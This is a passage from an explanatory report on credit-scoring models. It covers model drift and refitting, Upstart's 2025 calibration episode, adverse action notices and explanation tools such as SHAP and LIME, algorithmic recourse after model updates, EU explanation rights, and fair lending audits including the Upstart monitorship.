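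Securitization cannot be the only cause of such failures, because models kept failing after private securitization had almost disappeared. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) used records of millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans lenders had kept. They trained a model on each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in every year, which gave 169 combinations. The table shows some results for logistic regression on home purchase mortgages.

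| Year of training loans | Year of predicted loans | Error in the number of defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | 37% too few |
| 2007 | 2006 | 47% too many |
| 2007 | 2015 | 363% too many |
| 2015 | 2007 | 84% too few |
| 2012 | 2013 to 2016 | From 20% too few to 5% too many |

The models predicted defaults much better when the economy was steady. A random forest, a more flexible machine learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, usually did worse than logistic regression. Even with actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment instead of forecasts, the model trained on 2006 loans predicted 12 percent too few defaults on 2007 purchase loans and 32 percent too few on refinanced ones.

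One reason is that the importance of individual inputs changed. Among 2007 loans, borrowers who put no money down were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those with large down payments. Among 2016 loans, the difference was less than one point. A small down payment is much riskier when house prices are falling, because the borrower can soon owe more than the home is worth.

Kiefer and Mayock measured calibration, not ranking, so some of these models might still have ranked borrowers well. Their tests were also too favorable to the models, because a lender couldn't have trained on all the 2006 loans in time for 2007 decisions. The tests counted defaults over two years, so in January 2007 the newest loans with complete outcomes were from the end of 2004.

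### Payment relief during the pandemic

In 2020, repayment records became misleading. US unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in April, yet many borrowers who stopped paying never appeared as late. The CARES Act, which Congress passed that March, generally required a lender that let someone postpone payments to keep reporting the account as current if it had been current before. The government also paused payments on student loans it held.

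These payment relief measures protected people's credit records, but they made a clean record a less reliable sign of the ability to pay. Suppose 80 of 1,000 borrowers would normally default, and 50 of those 80 receive relief and appear current. The lender records only 30 defaults. A model that correctly predicted an 8 percent default rate in normal conditions now appears to have overestimated risk by a factor of about 2.7.

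If the lender refitted the hypothetical scoring model by lowering its starting value to match these records, every score would rise by roughly 60 points. The applicant who scored 578 would score about 638 and move from automatic rejection to further review. Her finances would not have changed, and relief might have ended by the time she had to repay.

The lender cannot easily correct the labels. Suppose another 100 borrowers took relief as a precaution and would have paid anyway. If the lender dropped everyone who received relief, it would record 30 defaults among 850 borrowers, or 3.5 percent. If it counted them all as defaulters, it would record 18 percent. The normal rate of 8 percent lies between the two, but the lender would not know where in that range it falls.

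The same records are also inputs to later models. A missed payment normally stays on a US credit report for up to seven years, so payments that lenders never reported as missed could affect scores long after relief ended. It is unclear how much this harmed real scoring models. FinRegLab says events like the pandemic can make representative training and testing data hard to find, but gives no figures.

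### Upstart's model in 2025

Models can also react too strongly to new data. In the third quarter of 2025, the online lender Upstart received more than 2 million applications, over 30 percent more than in the previous quarter. But its conversion rate, the share of applications that led to loans, fell from 23.9 to 20.6 percent, according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). At the earlier rate, the same applications would have produced about 69,000 more loans.

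Upstart executives said the model had detected signs of economic stress over the summer. It then approved fewer people, raised interest rates and offered some borrowers less money. The company's own index of economic risk rose by almost 0.2 points before falling back. Chief executive Dave Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting", but argued that this was better than reacting too little. In its press release, Upstart (2025) said the platform was "performing exactly as designed".

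Upstart's chief technology officer, Paul Gu, attributed part of the response to sampling error. The company has a lot of data, but its borrowers are still a small sample of the US population, so some apparent changes in risk are due to chance. Gu said a new calibration method should cut unwanted monthly swings in the conversion rate by about half.

Upstart did not explain the method, but a simple version shows the tradeoff. Suppose a lender expects 100 first missed payments a month. Chance typically moves the count by about 10 percent. If the lender fully adjusted its risk estimates to each month's count, applicants' estimates would swing by the same amount. If it moved its estimates only halfway toward each new figure, the typical swing would fall to about 6 percent. But if risk really rose by 30 percent, the estimates would rise by only 15 percent after one month and 22.5 percent after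 two.

It is unclear whether Upstart's model overreacted. Executives blamed the lower conversion rate mainly on the model's caution, but Gu also acknowledged that marketing had brought in applicants somewhat less likely to qualify. An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* found the explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. The best evidence would be how well the extra applicants the model refused would have repaid their loans, but Upstart cannot observe that. Girouard called the model "a constantly learning system", but the executives did not say whether staff approved each change, so the case is not clear evidence about online learning.

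### Responding to a warning

FinRegLab reports that bank reviewers typically examine a monitoring plan before a model goes into use. The plan lists the main risks, the measures that will track them and the steps staff should take if results change substantially. The table compares five possible steps.

| Response | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Override the model's decisions or change the cut-off | A sudden problem that staff understand before it appears in the data | Poor judgment by the staff |
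| Recalibrate | Default rates that are wrong by a similar factor at every score | A faulty ranking |
| Refit | Outdated weights | Missing information or misleading labels |
| Fall back to an older model | A fault that a recent update introduced | A change in the economy that the older model also fails to reflect |
| Suspend lending | Continuing losses while staff look for the cause | The lack of new repayment data |

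Recalibrating the subprime models would not have been enough, because their errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. Raising everyone's predicted risk by the same factor would have penalized safer borrowers and still underestimated the risk of the riskiest. A lender could have responded sooner by demanding more documentation or refusing some types of loan, but staff would have had to override a model whose recent record looked good.

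Upstart takes the opposite view of overrides. "We don't overrule the model," Girouard said on the call. This policy keeps managers from loosening standards to meet a sales target, but it also prevents staff from correcting the model quickly when they know something the data do not yet reflect. A lender could instead let staff tighten standards immediately but require independent approval to loosen them. That rule would limit losses, but it would not help creditworthy people whom an overly strict model refused.

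Falling back to an older model is often the fastest way to undo a bad update, but it works only if the lender has kept that model running and its default probabilities up to date. A lender that updates often must also decide how far back to go. Last month's version may have the same fault. The newest version with a full year of outcomes is at least a year old, and it was trained on loans that were already at least a year old, so its training data is at least two years out of date.

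Suspending lending prevents losses on new loans, but it also denies credit to good borrowers and cuts off the loan outcomes that would show when it is safe to resume. A lender could still collect some of that evidence by making a small number of loans under close review.

### When automatic refitting helps

Automatic refitting works best when a change lasts longer than labels take to arrive, the inputs capture it, and a default still means what it used to. If heavy use of available credit gradually became a weaker warning sign over five years, a monthly refit could track the change with a lag of about a year.

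A short shock is harder to handle. Suppose a recession raises defaults on loans made from January to June, and the economy then recovers. Outcomes for the January loans aren't complete until the following January, so the refitted model scores applicants as riskier after default risk has fallen. Earlier signals, such as first missed payments, would shorten the delay, but they are noisier and may cause the kind of overreaction that Upstart described.

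Automated testing may not catch a refitted model that has learned the wrong pattern. In the monthly contest that Amed and colleagues propose, payment relief could hide defaults in both the training loans and the later test loans. The winner might then be the model that best predicted who would receive relief. A lender could reduce this risk by also testing each competing model on loans from earlier recessions and recoveries, and by halting automatic releases when unemployment rises while recorded defaults fall.

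Another option is to train on loans from many different years. Kiefer and Mayock trained models on every year except the one they wanted to predict. With logistic regression, this generally avoided the most extreme errors of the single-year models, although one version predicted 563 percent too many defaults on refinanced loans from 2015. The random forest still made large errors, predicting about 216 percent too many defaults on 2007 purchase loans. The test also used loans made after the year being predicted, which a real lender would not have had. A lender that trains on a long history will also adapt more slowly when the economy changes permanently, and in the first months it has little evidence to tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

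## Telling applicants why they were refused

Lenders keep their monitoring results private, so a refused applicant learns about the model mainly from an adverse action notice. US law requires a lender to send one when it refuses credit or worsens the terms, and the notice must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Those reasons are hard to identify when a model combines hundreds of inputs. They may also be out of date by the time the applicant reapplies if the lender has refitted the model.

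### What a notice must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, according to *Comment for 1002.9* in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B. A lender that refuses can state its reasons at once or wait for the applicant to ask. If it waits, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Similar duties apply when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

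The lender's reasons must be specific and describe factors it actually used. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The lender must include every principal reason, although the CFPB advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if "too short a time at your address" would be clearer.

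When a person reviews the model's result, the refusal notice may have to explain both the result and the review. If a refit moved the applicant into further review and a loan officer then refused the application, the notice would need to give reasons from the model and from the officer's own assessment.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of credit checks. The lender must still give the reasons for its decision separately, so an applicant can receive two lists that differ.

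FinRegLab identifies three aims behind these rules. The rules should make it harder for lenders to discriminate, because lenders must explain their decisions. They should let applicants spot errors, such as a default on a student loan they never took out. They should also show applicants how their finances affect their access to credit. A reason can serve one of these aims but not another. Someone refused because of a past bankruptcy can check that the record is correct, but if it is, they can't remove it for several years.

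The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It wrote that a lender could not excuse a bad notice by saying its model was too complicated to understand. In a footnote, it added that lenders must be able to validate any method that explains a model by approximating it. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first released in September 2023, the bureau wrote that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons did not match the real ones.

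The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 withdrawn documents in all and advised lawyers on how to keep using them in court.

Despite the withdrawal, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific, accurate reasons. The official commentary also warns lenders not to tick the closest reason on a sample form if they did not use that reason. But the bureau no longer states explicitly that lenders must validate the software behind their notices. A court could infer that duty from the accuracy requirement, since a lender that has never tested its software can hardly know whether the reasons are right.

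### From a score to four reasons

In the hypothetical scoring model described earlier, each input adds or subtracts points separately, so a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points for each input from a benchmark. The CFPB's commentary suggests using people just above the minimum passing score, or all applicants, as the benchmark, and allows other methods that give similar results. FinRegLab reports that many lenders instead use approved applicants, and that some measure how far the applicant fell below the highest possible score.

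The table shows how many points the applicant who scored 578 loses on each input under three of these comparisons. It is based on three assumed profiles. The average approved applicant uses 20 percent of her available credit and has 0.1 late payments, a 14-year credit history and one recent application. The average person just above 600 uses 80 percent of her available credit and has 0.6 late payments, a six-year history and 1.5 recent applications. The best possible file has a 20-year history and no debt, late payments or recent applications.

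| Input | Her file | Compared with approved applicants | Compared with people just above 600 | Compared with the best possible file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use | 85% | 56 | 4 | 74 |
| Late payments | 1 | 31 | 14 | 35 |
| Length of history | 4 years | 29 | 6 | 46 |
| Recent applications | 2 | 9 | 4 | 17 |

Compared with approved applicants overall, the applicant's biggest problem is her heavy use of credit, but people just above the cut-off use nearly as much. All four inputs would fit on her notice. With 500 inputs, the choice of comparison could determine which reasons she saw.

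Subtraction does not work when inputs interact. Suppose the comparison applicant scores 700 in a machine learning model. Giving that applicant our borrower's credit use lowers the score to 670, and giving only her late payment lowers it to 680. Giving both lowers it to 620, because the model treats the combination as especially risky. The total loss is 80 points, but the separate losses of 30 and 20 add up to only 50.

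Shapley values divide the loss by averaging over the orders in which the inputs could change. Credit use costs 30 points if it changes first and 60 if it changes second, an average of 45. The late payment costs 20 or 50, an average of 35. Together they account for all 80 points. For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = (1 / *n*!) × Σ [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where the sum covers all *n*! possible orders. *S* is the set of inputs that change before *i*, and *f* is the score when those inputs come from the applicant's file and the rest from the comparison. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so lenders use software that takes shortcuts or estimates the average. A popular package is called SHAP.

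The lender then groups related inputs. In FinRegLab's worked example, the four inputs with the largest Shapley values are counts of late payments on bank cards and store cards over the last 30 and 90 days. Without grouping, they would fill the whole notice. The table shows the grouped reasons and what happens when the lender tests the first one by replacing the late-payment counts with those of a good applicant. A higher value means the factor raised the predicted risk more.

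| Reason on the notice | Inputs in the group | Total Shapley value | Total after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts | 4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Credit utilization too high | 2 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Unsecured balances too high | 1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The delinquency reason disappears and the predicted risk falls, as should happen if the reason was accurate. This is called a perturbation test. Lenders can repeat it for each reason and for many applicants, and also check whether changing a lower-ranked factor would have helped more. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test is imperfect because the same problem can appear in several groups.

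Grouping involves judgment too. If the lender in this example reported 30-day and 90-day delinquencies separately, their totals would be 0.4 and 0.3. They would take up two of the four places on the notice, and the lender would have to leave out either the unsecured balances or the bankruptcy. If the groups are very broad, the applicant learns little, since "poor credit history" could cover almost anything.

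A reason for refusal is harder to word when both high and low values of a factor raise the predicted risk. Some models treat people who use very little credit as riskier than people who use a moderate amount, so "credit use too high" would be false for some applicants. A lender can write separate reasons for the two cases, or constrain the model so that more credit use never lowers the predicted risk. The constraint makes notices simpler but may make predictions less accurate.

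Some lenders once avoided these problems with a proxy, a simple linear model trained to imitate the complex one. They explained the proxy's decisions and put those reasons on the notice. Suppose a complex model deducts 40 points from people who use none or all of their available credit, and nothing from people in the middle. A straight line through that pattern could be flat, and then credit use would never appear on the notice as a reason. FinRegLab now says lenders should not use proxy models for notices, because these models can't accurately measure how much each input mattered.

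### How accurate the reasons are

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), FinRegLab and economists at Stanford tested several explanation tools. They took 3,000 credit card applicants whom a gradient-boosted model would have refused because it put their chance of default above 10 percent. Software companies and the researchers then used the tools to identify the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

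To check the answers, the researchers took each refused person and found another applicant who closely matched them on the four named inputs. If those inputs led to the refusal, the model should usually refuse the matching applicant too. The table shows how often it accepted the match, so lower figures are better.

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Complex models | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
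| Largest harmful SHAP values | 4% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% |
| At random | 33% | 27% |

LIME fits a small linear model around each applicant, so it is a kind of local proxy. On complex models it did little better than chance. How a lender uses SHAP also matters. Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so they could give an input that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With one of these tools, the complex models accepted 24 percent of the matches.

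Accurate reasons didn't always show applicants how to get approved. When the researchers improved the four inputs that the best tool had named, the complex models approved only 15 percent of the refused applicants. Each of several hundred inputs had a small effect, and many applicants were far from the cut-off. The researchers also noted that changing inputs one at a time ignores how they change together. Someone who pays off a credit card with a personal loan, for example, may improve one input and worsen another.

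Good tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal. When two tools explained the same complex model's decision about the same applicant, based on the largest harmful SHAP values, they had an average of 1.8 inputs out of four in common. Grouping inputs with similar descriptions raised this to 2.25. Pairs of LIME tools had an average of only 0.3 in common. Two lenders could therefore use the same model and both pass reasonable accuracy tests, yet give an applicant partly different reasons.

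Switching models also changed the reasons. With the better SHAP tools, the logistic regression and the gradient-boosted model shared about one reason in four. That suggests how much notices could change if a lender replaced one type of model with the other. Refitting a model keeps its design, so the reasons would probably change less, but the study did not test this. The study compared lists of inputs, not the grouped and reworded reasons that applicants receive.

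There is less evidence on whether lenders' actual notices are accurate. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes auto lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs, and who had not checked whether their methods for choosing reasons gave accurate results. Examiners told the lenders to test these methods, and the lenders reported back on their work. The CFPB did not say how many notices were wrong or how many lenders it had examined.

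### Whether the information helps applicants

People can act on information about their credit. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman describe an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Messages telling some of the borrowers that they could view their credit score reduced late payments and raised scores. A survey of some participants suggested that the messages had corrected overly optimistic beliefs about their credit.

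That evidence comes from disclosing scores to existing borrowers rather than giving reasons to people who have just been refused. A score is a single number that people can track over time, while an adverse action notice arrives once and may list factors they cannot change. There seems to be no comparable experiment on these notices, although lenders could run one by randomly varying the wording they send to applicants. FinRegLab reports that even ordinary customer testing of notices is relatively rare.

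The evidence on error correction is also indirect. In a 2012 study of about 1,000 consumers, the Federal Trade Commission found that one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it. For about one in 20, the corrections raised a score by more than 25 points. But the researchers helped participants review their credit reports, which is help most refused applicants don't get. The study therefore shows that there are errors worth finding, but it didn't measure how often a notice leads someone to find them.

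### When the model changes before the applicant returns

The reasons in a notice come from the version of the model that made the decision, but an applicant who tries again will usually be scored by a newer one. Suppose the woman who scored 578 is told that she uses too much of her available credit. She has a $10,000 limit and pays off $2,600, which lowers her use from 85 to 59 percent. The old version would now give her 601 points, just enough to avoid automatic rejection.

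Meanwhile, the lender has refitted the model. The weight on credit use has fallen from 1.5 to 1.2, and the weight on a late payment has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. If nothing else has changed, she scores 594 and the lender rejects her again. The first notice was accurate, and US law does not require the lender to approve someone who has fixed the problems it listed. But she has paid off $2,600 partly to meet a standard the lender no longer uses.

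Researchers call a set of changes that would reverse a refusal "recourse". In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) studied how often recourse fails after a model is retrained. They calculated recourse for the people a model rejected, retrained the same type of model on newer or corrected data, and checked whether the new version would accept those people if they made the recommended changes. Retraining invalidated some recourse in their tests on credit, education and criminal justice data.

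They also showed that, under simple assumptions, the recourse that requires the smallest change is the most likely to fail. Most methods look for the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, which leaves no margin if the model changes. If the woman had paid off $4,000, she would have scored 613 under the old version and 603 under the new one, so the extra $1,400 would have protected her from this particular refit.

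For a linear model whose cut-off line moves by a distance δ against applicants, Rawal and colleagues estimate the share of recourse that fails as

1 − e^(−ρδ),

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which recourse clears the old line. If that average is 10 points and the line moves by 5, about 39 percent fails. If the line moves by 10, about 63 percent does. The formula assumes that the search for recourse is equally likely to stop at each step past the line, which real software may not do, so these percentages are only illustrative.

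Pawelczyk and colleagues showed in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2023) that removing just two training records and retraining could invalidate up to 95 percent of recourse. They chose the records to do the most damage, so an ordinary refit should be much less disruptive. The result still shows that a lender cannot judge the effect of an update by how little data changed.

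Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, propose looking for recourse that would work under a range of plausible future models. They prove an upper limit on the extra effort this requires of the applicant, but that effort is wasted if the model changes less than expected.

The world can also change while the model stays the same. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is refused a loan and told to get a degree. By the time she graduates, inflation or a change in the job market may mean the degree no longer raises her income enough to get the loan. Our borrower could likewise fall short if the lender raised its cut-off from 600 to 620 in a recession.

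In simulations, De Toni and colleagues kept the model fixed and let applicants' circumstances follow a trend. The stronger the trend, the more often recourse had failed by the 50th time step, even when it included a safety margin. They prove that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make the recourse fail. They propose instead to forecast each person's circumstances on the date she expects to finish the recommended changes. This method did better in the simulations, but a lender would need a good forecast and would have to know how long she would take.

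They also derive a limit on how much a changing linear model can affect one person. If her file stays the same and each input lies between −*k* and *k*, her score can change by at most

*k* × √*d* × (distance between the old and new weights),

where *d* is the number of inputs. With 400 inputs instead of four, the worst case is ten times as large for the same distance between the weights. A lender could use this limit to warn applicants when advice might soon expire, although most refits would change a score by much less.

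*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) discusses earlier work by Ferrario and Loi, who call it an "unfortunate counterfactual event" when a model update invalidates advice that someone has received. They try to prevent this by adding the recommended changes to the training data as examples, which makes the new version more likely to accept people who follow them. This would be risky in lending, because the lender would be training the model on the assumption that these people repay, before seeing whether they do.

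A lender could instead honor its advice for a limited time, for example by promising to use the old version to assess anyone who makes the stated changes within six months. In the example, the new version predicts that 10 percent of borrowers with the woman's improved file will default, compared with 9.1 percent of those exactly at the cut-off. Honoring the advice would therefore lead to about one extra default per 100 such loans. There could be far more if the lender had replaced the old version because it badly underestimated risk, so the promise would need an exception for serious faults.

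Frequent updates also complicate the notice. A lender that waits for applicants to request reasons may have to produce them as late as 120 days after receiving a complete application. By then, a model refit monthly could be about four versions past the one used for the decision, and an online learning system could have changed thousands of times. Running the applicant's file through the current version might produce reasons that had nothing to do with her refusal, so the lender should calculate and save the reasons when it makes the decision.

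The lender would also have to keep checking that its explanation method works. FinRegLab reports that some banks have automated such checks for individual models. A lender could run the perturbation test on a sample of refused applicants after every refit, and hold back the new version if the reasons fail the test. An online learning system has no pause between updates for this, so the lender would have to test the reasons on a schedule, and some notices would go out before it found a fault.

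### Records for a later challenge

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) notes that applicants have five years to sue over a refusal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for only 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. A lender could lawfully delete a file almost three years before the deadline for a suit, unless it knew of an investigation or a legal claim.

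The retention rule covers the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice. It applies even to some applications that were never finished, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. It does not spell out that a lender must keep a working copy of the model. Without one, an investigator could read the reasons but could not check them. To repeat the decision, the lender would need all of the following:

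| What to keep | Why an investigator would need it |
|---|---|
| The inputs exactly as the model received them | A credit bureau may have corrected the file since |
| The model's weights and software at that moment | A later version may give a different score |
| The cut-off, automatic refusal rules and any staff override | The model may not have caused the refusal |
| The comparison group and explanation settings | Changing either can change the reasons |
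| The grouping rules and the notice | A correct calculation may have led to the wrong wording |

Storing a copy of the model for each decision need not take much space. A model with 1,000 weights takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a lender that saved a copy for each of 20,000 decisions would need about 160 megabytes. For a larger model, the lender could save one starting version and a log of every later update, then replay the log up to the decision. This works only if replaying the updates gives exactly the same result each time, which the lender would have to test in advance.

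### Explanation rights in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Applicants subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear whether this covered a credit bureau that only supplied a score and left the decision to a lender.

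In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The bureau explained its method in outline but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could have refused to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender because it did not know how the score worked.

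In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said the person was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to a regulator or court, which would decide how much to disclose.

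Two newer laws add to these rights. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, lets consumers request an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. The AI Act creates a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The high-risk rules for credit scoring start in December 2027.

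A US applicant gets reasons, or an offer of reasons, after every refusal, but the reasons can be as brief as "length of residence". The European rights can produce a fuller explanation, but mostly for people who know to ask. The Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a company could say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company could tell the applicant who scored 578 that she would have scored 601 if she had been using 59 percent of her available credit. Unlike advice about her next application, that statement stays true after the model is refitted, because it describes a decision already made.

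## Testing for discrimination when the model keeps changing

An applicant can learn from a notice that she used too much of her credit, but not whether the lender refuses Black applicants more often than white ones. Finding that out requires comparing decisions about many people. The answer applies to the model that made those decisions and may change with every refit.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Examples include subtracting points for being a woman and using a close proxy, which is an input that predicts default only or mainly because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. Disparate impact requires no intent. For example, a rule refusing everyone with less than two years of US credit history does not mention national origin but could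 exclude many recent immigrants. The lender would have to show that the rule met a business need, and could still lose if another rule met that need equally well with less harm.

Most of the audit methods described here developed while federal regulators applied both ideas to all consumer lending. In July 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

### How a fair lending audit works

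The most detailed public example is an audit of Upstart's model by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, which explained its methods in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021).

Outside mortgages, lenders usually don't know applicants' race or sex, so auditors have to estimate them. Relman Colfax inferred sex from first names. It estimated race and national origin from surnames and addresses combined. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and her neighborhood contains four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The odds that she is Black rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 percent. The audit then counts her as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

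These estimates can understate a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 45 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white ones. Half its applicants have an 80 percent estimated chance of being Black, and the other half a 20 percent chance. If approval doesn't otherwise depend on names or addresses, the estimated approval rates will be 49.8 and 55.2 percent, a gap of about 5 points instead of 15. The error is smaller when names and addresses separate the groups more clearly.

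The auditor next compares outcomes using the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. In the example, the true ratio is 45 / 60 = 0.75. If a refit raises the approval rates to 51 and 63 percent, the ratio becomes 51 / 63 = 0.81.

The refit has crossed a customary line at 0.80, a rule of thumb that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission developed for hiring. The ratio alone does not prove that a model is lawful or unlawful. Relman Colfax used a line of 0.90, so both versions would have prompted a search for alternatives. It argued that a stricter line makes sense for automated models because developers can change and retest them more easily than most hiring procedures.

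Results can also differ by chance. If the lender tested each version on a different 1,000 applicants from each group, a change from 0.75 to 0.81 could easily be luck. A change at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the two versions were the same. Testing both versions on the same applicants removes much of this noise.

The ratio is also a poor measure of differences in refusal rates when most people are approved. A lender that approved 90 percent of one group and 99 percent of another would have a ratio of 0.91 but refuse the first group ten times as often.

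For interest rates, Relman Colfax divided the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation across all applicants. If one group paid 22 percent on average, the other paid 20 percent and the standard deviation was 8 points, the result would be 0.25, just below the firm's threshold of 0.30.

The firm did not adjust these comparisons for creditworthiness, since a lender may be able to replace the criteria it uses to judge creditworthiness. Without that adjustment, a low ratio does not show that a lender treated similar borrowers differently. The firm also wrote that such disparities are common in credit models.

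An inquiry into the Apple Card shows what comparing similar applicants can add. In 2019 a software developer complained publicly that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they shared their finances. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants to Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Spouses who share money can have very different credit records, for example if one is only an authorized user on the other's card. The inquiry is good evidence that a striking difference between two people can mislead, but comparing people with similar credit files can't show whether a different way of evaluating those files would be fairer.

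If an audit finds a substantial disparity, the auditor next asks whether the model serves a legitimate business need. Predicting default generally counts as one. Upstart's model also predicts early repayment, which reduces the interest investors earn. Relman Colfax assumed that Upstart could justify its model and did not test that assumption.

The auditor then looks for a less discriminatory alternative. Relman Colfax's software tried many combinations of inputs and training settings and recorded each resulting model's accuracy and disparities. The firm would not recommend an alternative that was meaningfully less accurate, failed ordinary validation or created a substantial new disparity for another group.

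That last condition still allows small tradeoffs between groups. In the firm's hypothetical example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any worsening would block this alternative, but a threshold of 0.90 allows it.

### The Upstart monitorship

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended certain colleges that mainly served minority students. Upstart disputed this. That December the company, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

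Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges as a group ranked equally with the rest. The monitor tested only the changed model, so its results don't show how much these steps helped.

Upstart gave the monitor unusual access to its data and modeling methods, but the safeguards for confidential information made the testing slower than an internal audit would have been. Upstart supplied the estimates of applicants' race and sex, and the public reports omit the exact approval ratios. The audit did not cover marketing or applicants whom none of Upstart's partner banks would have considered.

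The monitor found no evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs could identify borrowers aged 62 or older, but the monitor did not find that this was the main reason they predicted repayment. Upstart agreed to limit such inputs further. Such a limit might treat every credit history longer than ten years as ten years. The monitor could not rule out that combinations of inputs in the model acted as proxies.

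It did find a substantial disparity in approvals for Black applicants, whose approval ratio was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again a year later. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Upstart called the disparity for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

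In Relman Colfax's 2022 report, which has the same title as the earlier one, the monitor compared two alternatives with Upstart's model.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
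| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Expected annual return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |
| Predicting default alone | About the same | Misses more defaulters but wrongly flags fewer people who repay |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's own predictions were correct, although tests suggested that all three models overestimated defaults. The models were also trained only on loans that Upstart had approved. The figures still show that the cost would fall on Upstart's lenders and investors, who expected to earn less. Upstart earns a fee on each loan and would have gained directly from making more of them.

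Small differences in accuracy between models may not last. The monitor trained simplified versions of Upstart's model and an alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better in two of five groups of those later loans. This evidence is only suggestive, because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose which inputs the alternative would leave out.

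Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Suppose Upstart's model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five sets of loans, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. Upstart compared models set by set, so it would conclude that the alternative was reliably worse. The monitor considered how far the current model's average error might vary by chance. In this example that is about 7 points either way, so the monitor would accept the alternative's 5-point increase.

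Upstart's test is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, since it tests both models on the same easy and hard loans. But it doesn't show whether the difference matters, and the monitor's test doesn't fully show that either. The monitor's range was 10 points with five sets of loans and would have been about 5 with 15, so how much accuracy a lender could be expected to give up depended on how much testing it did.

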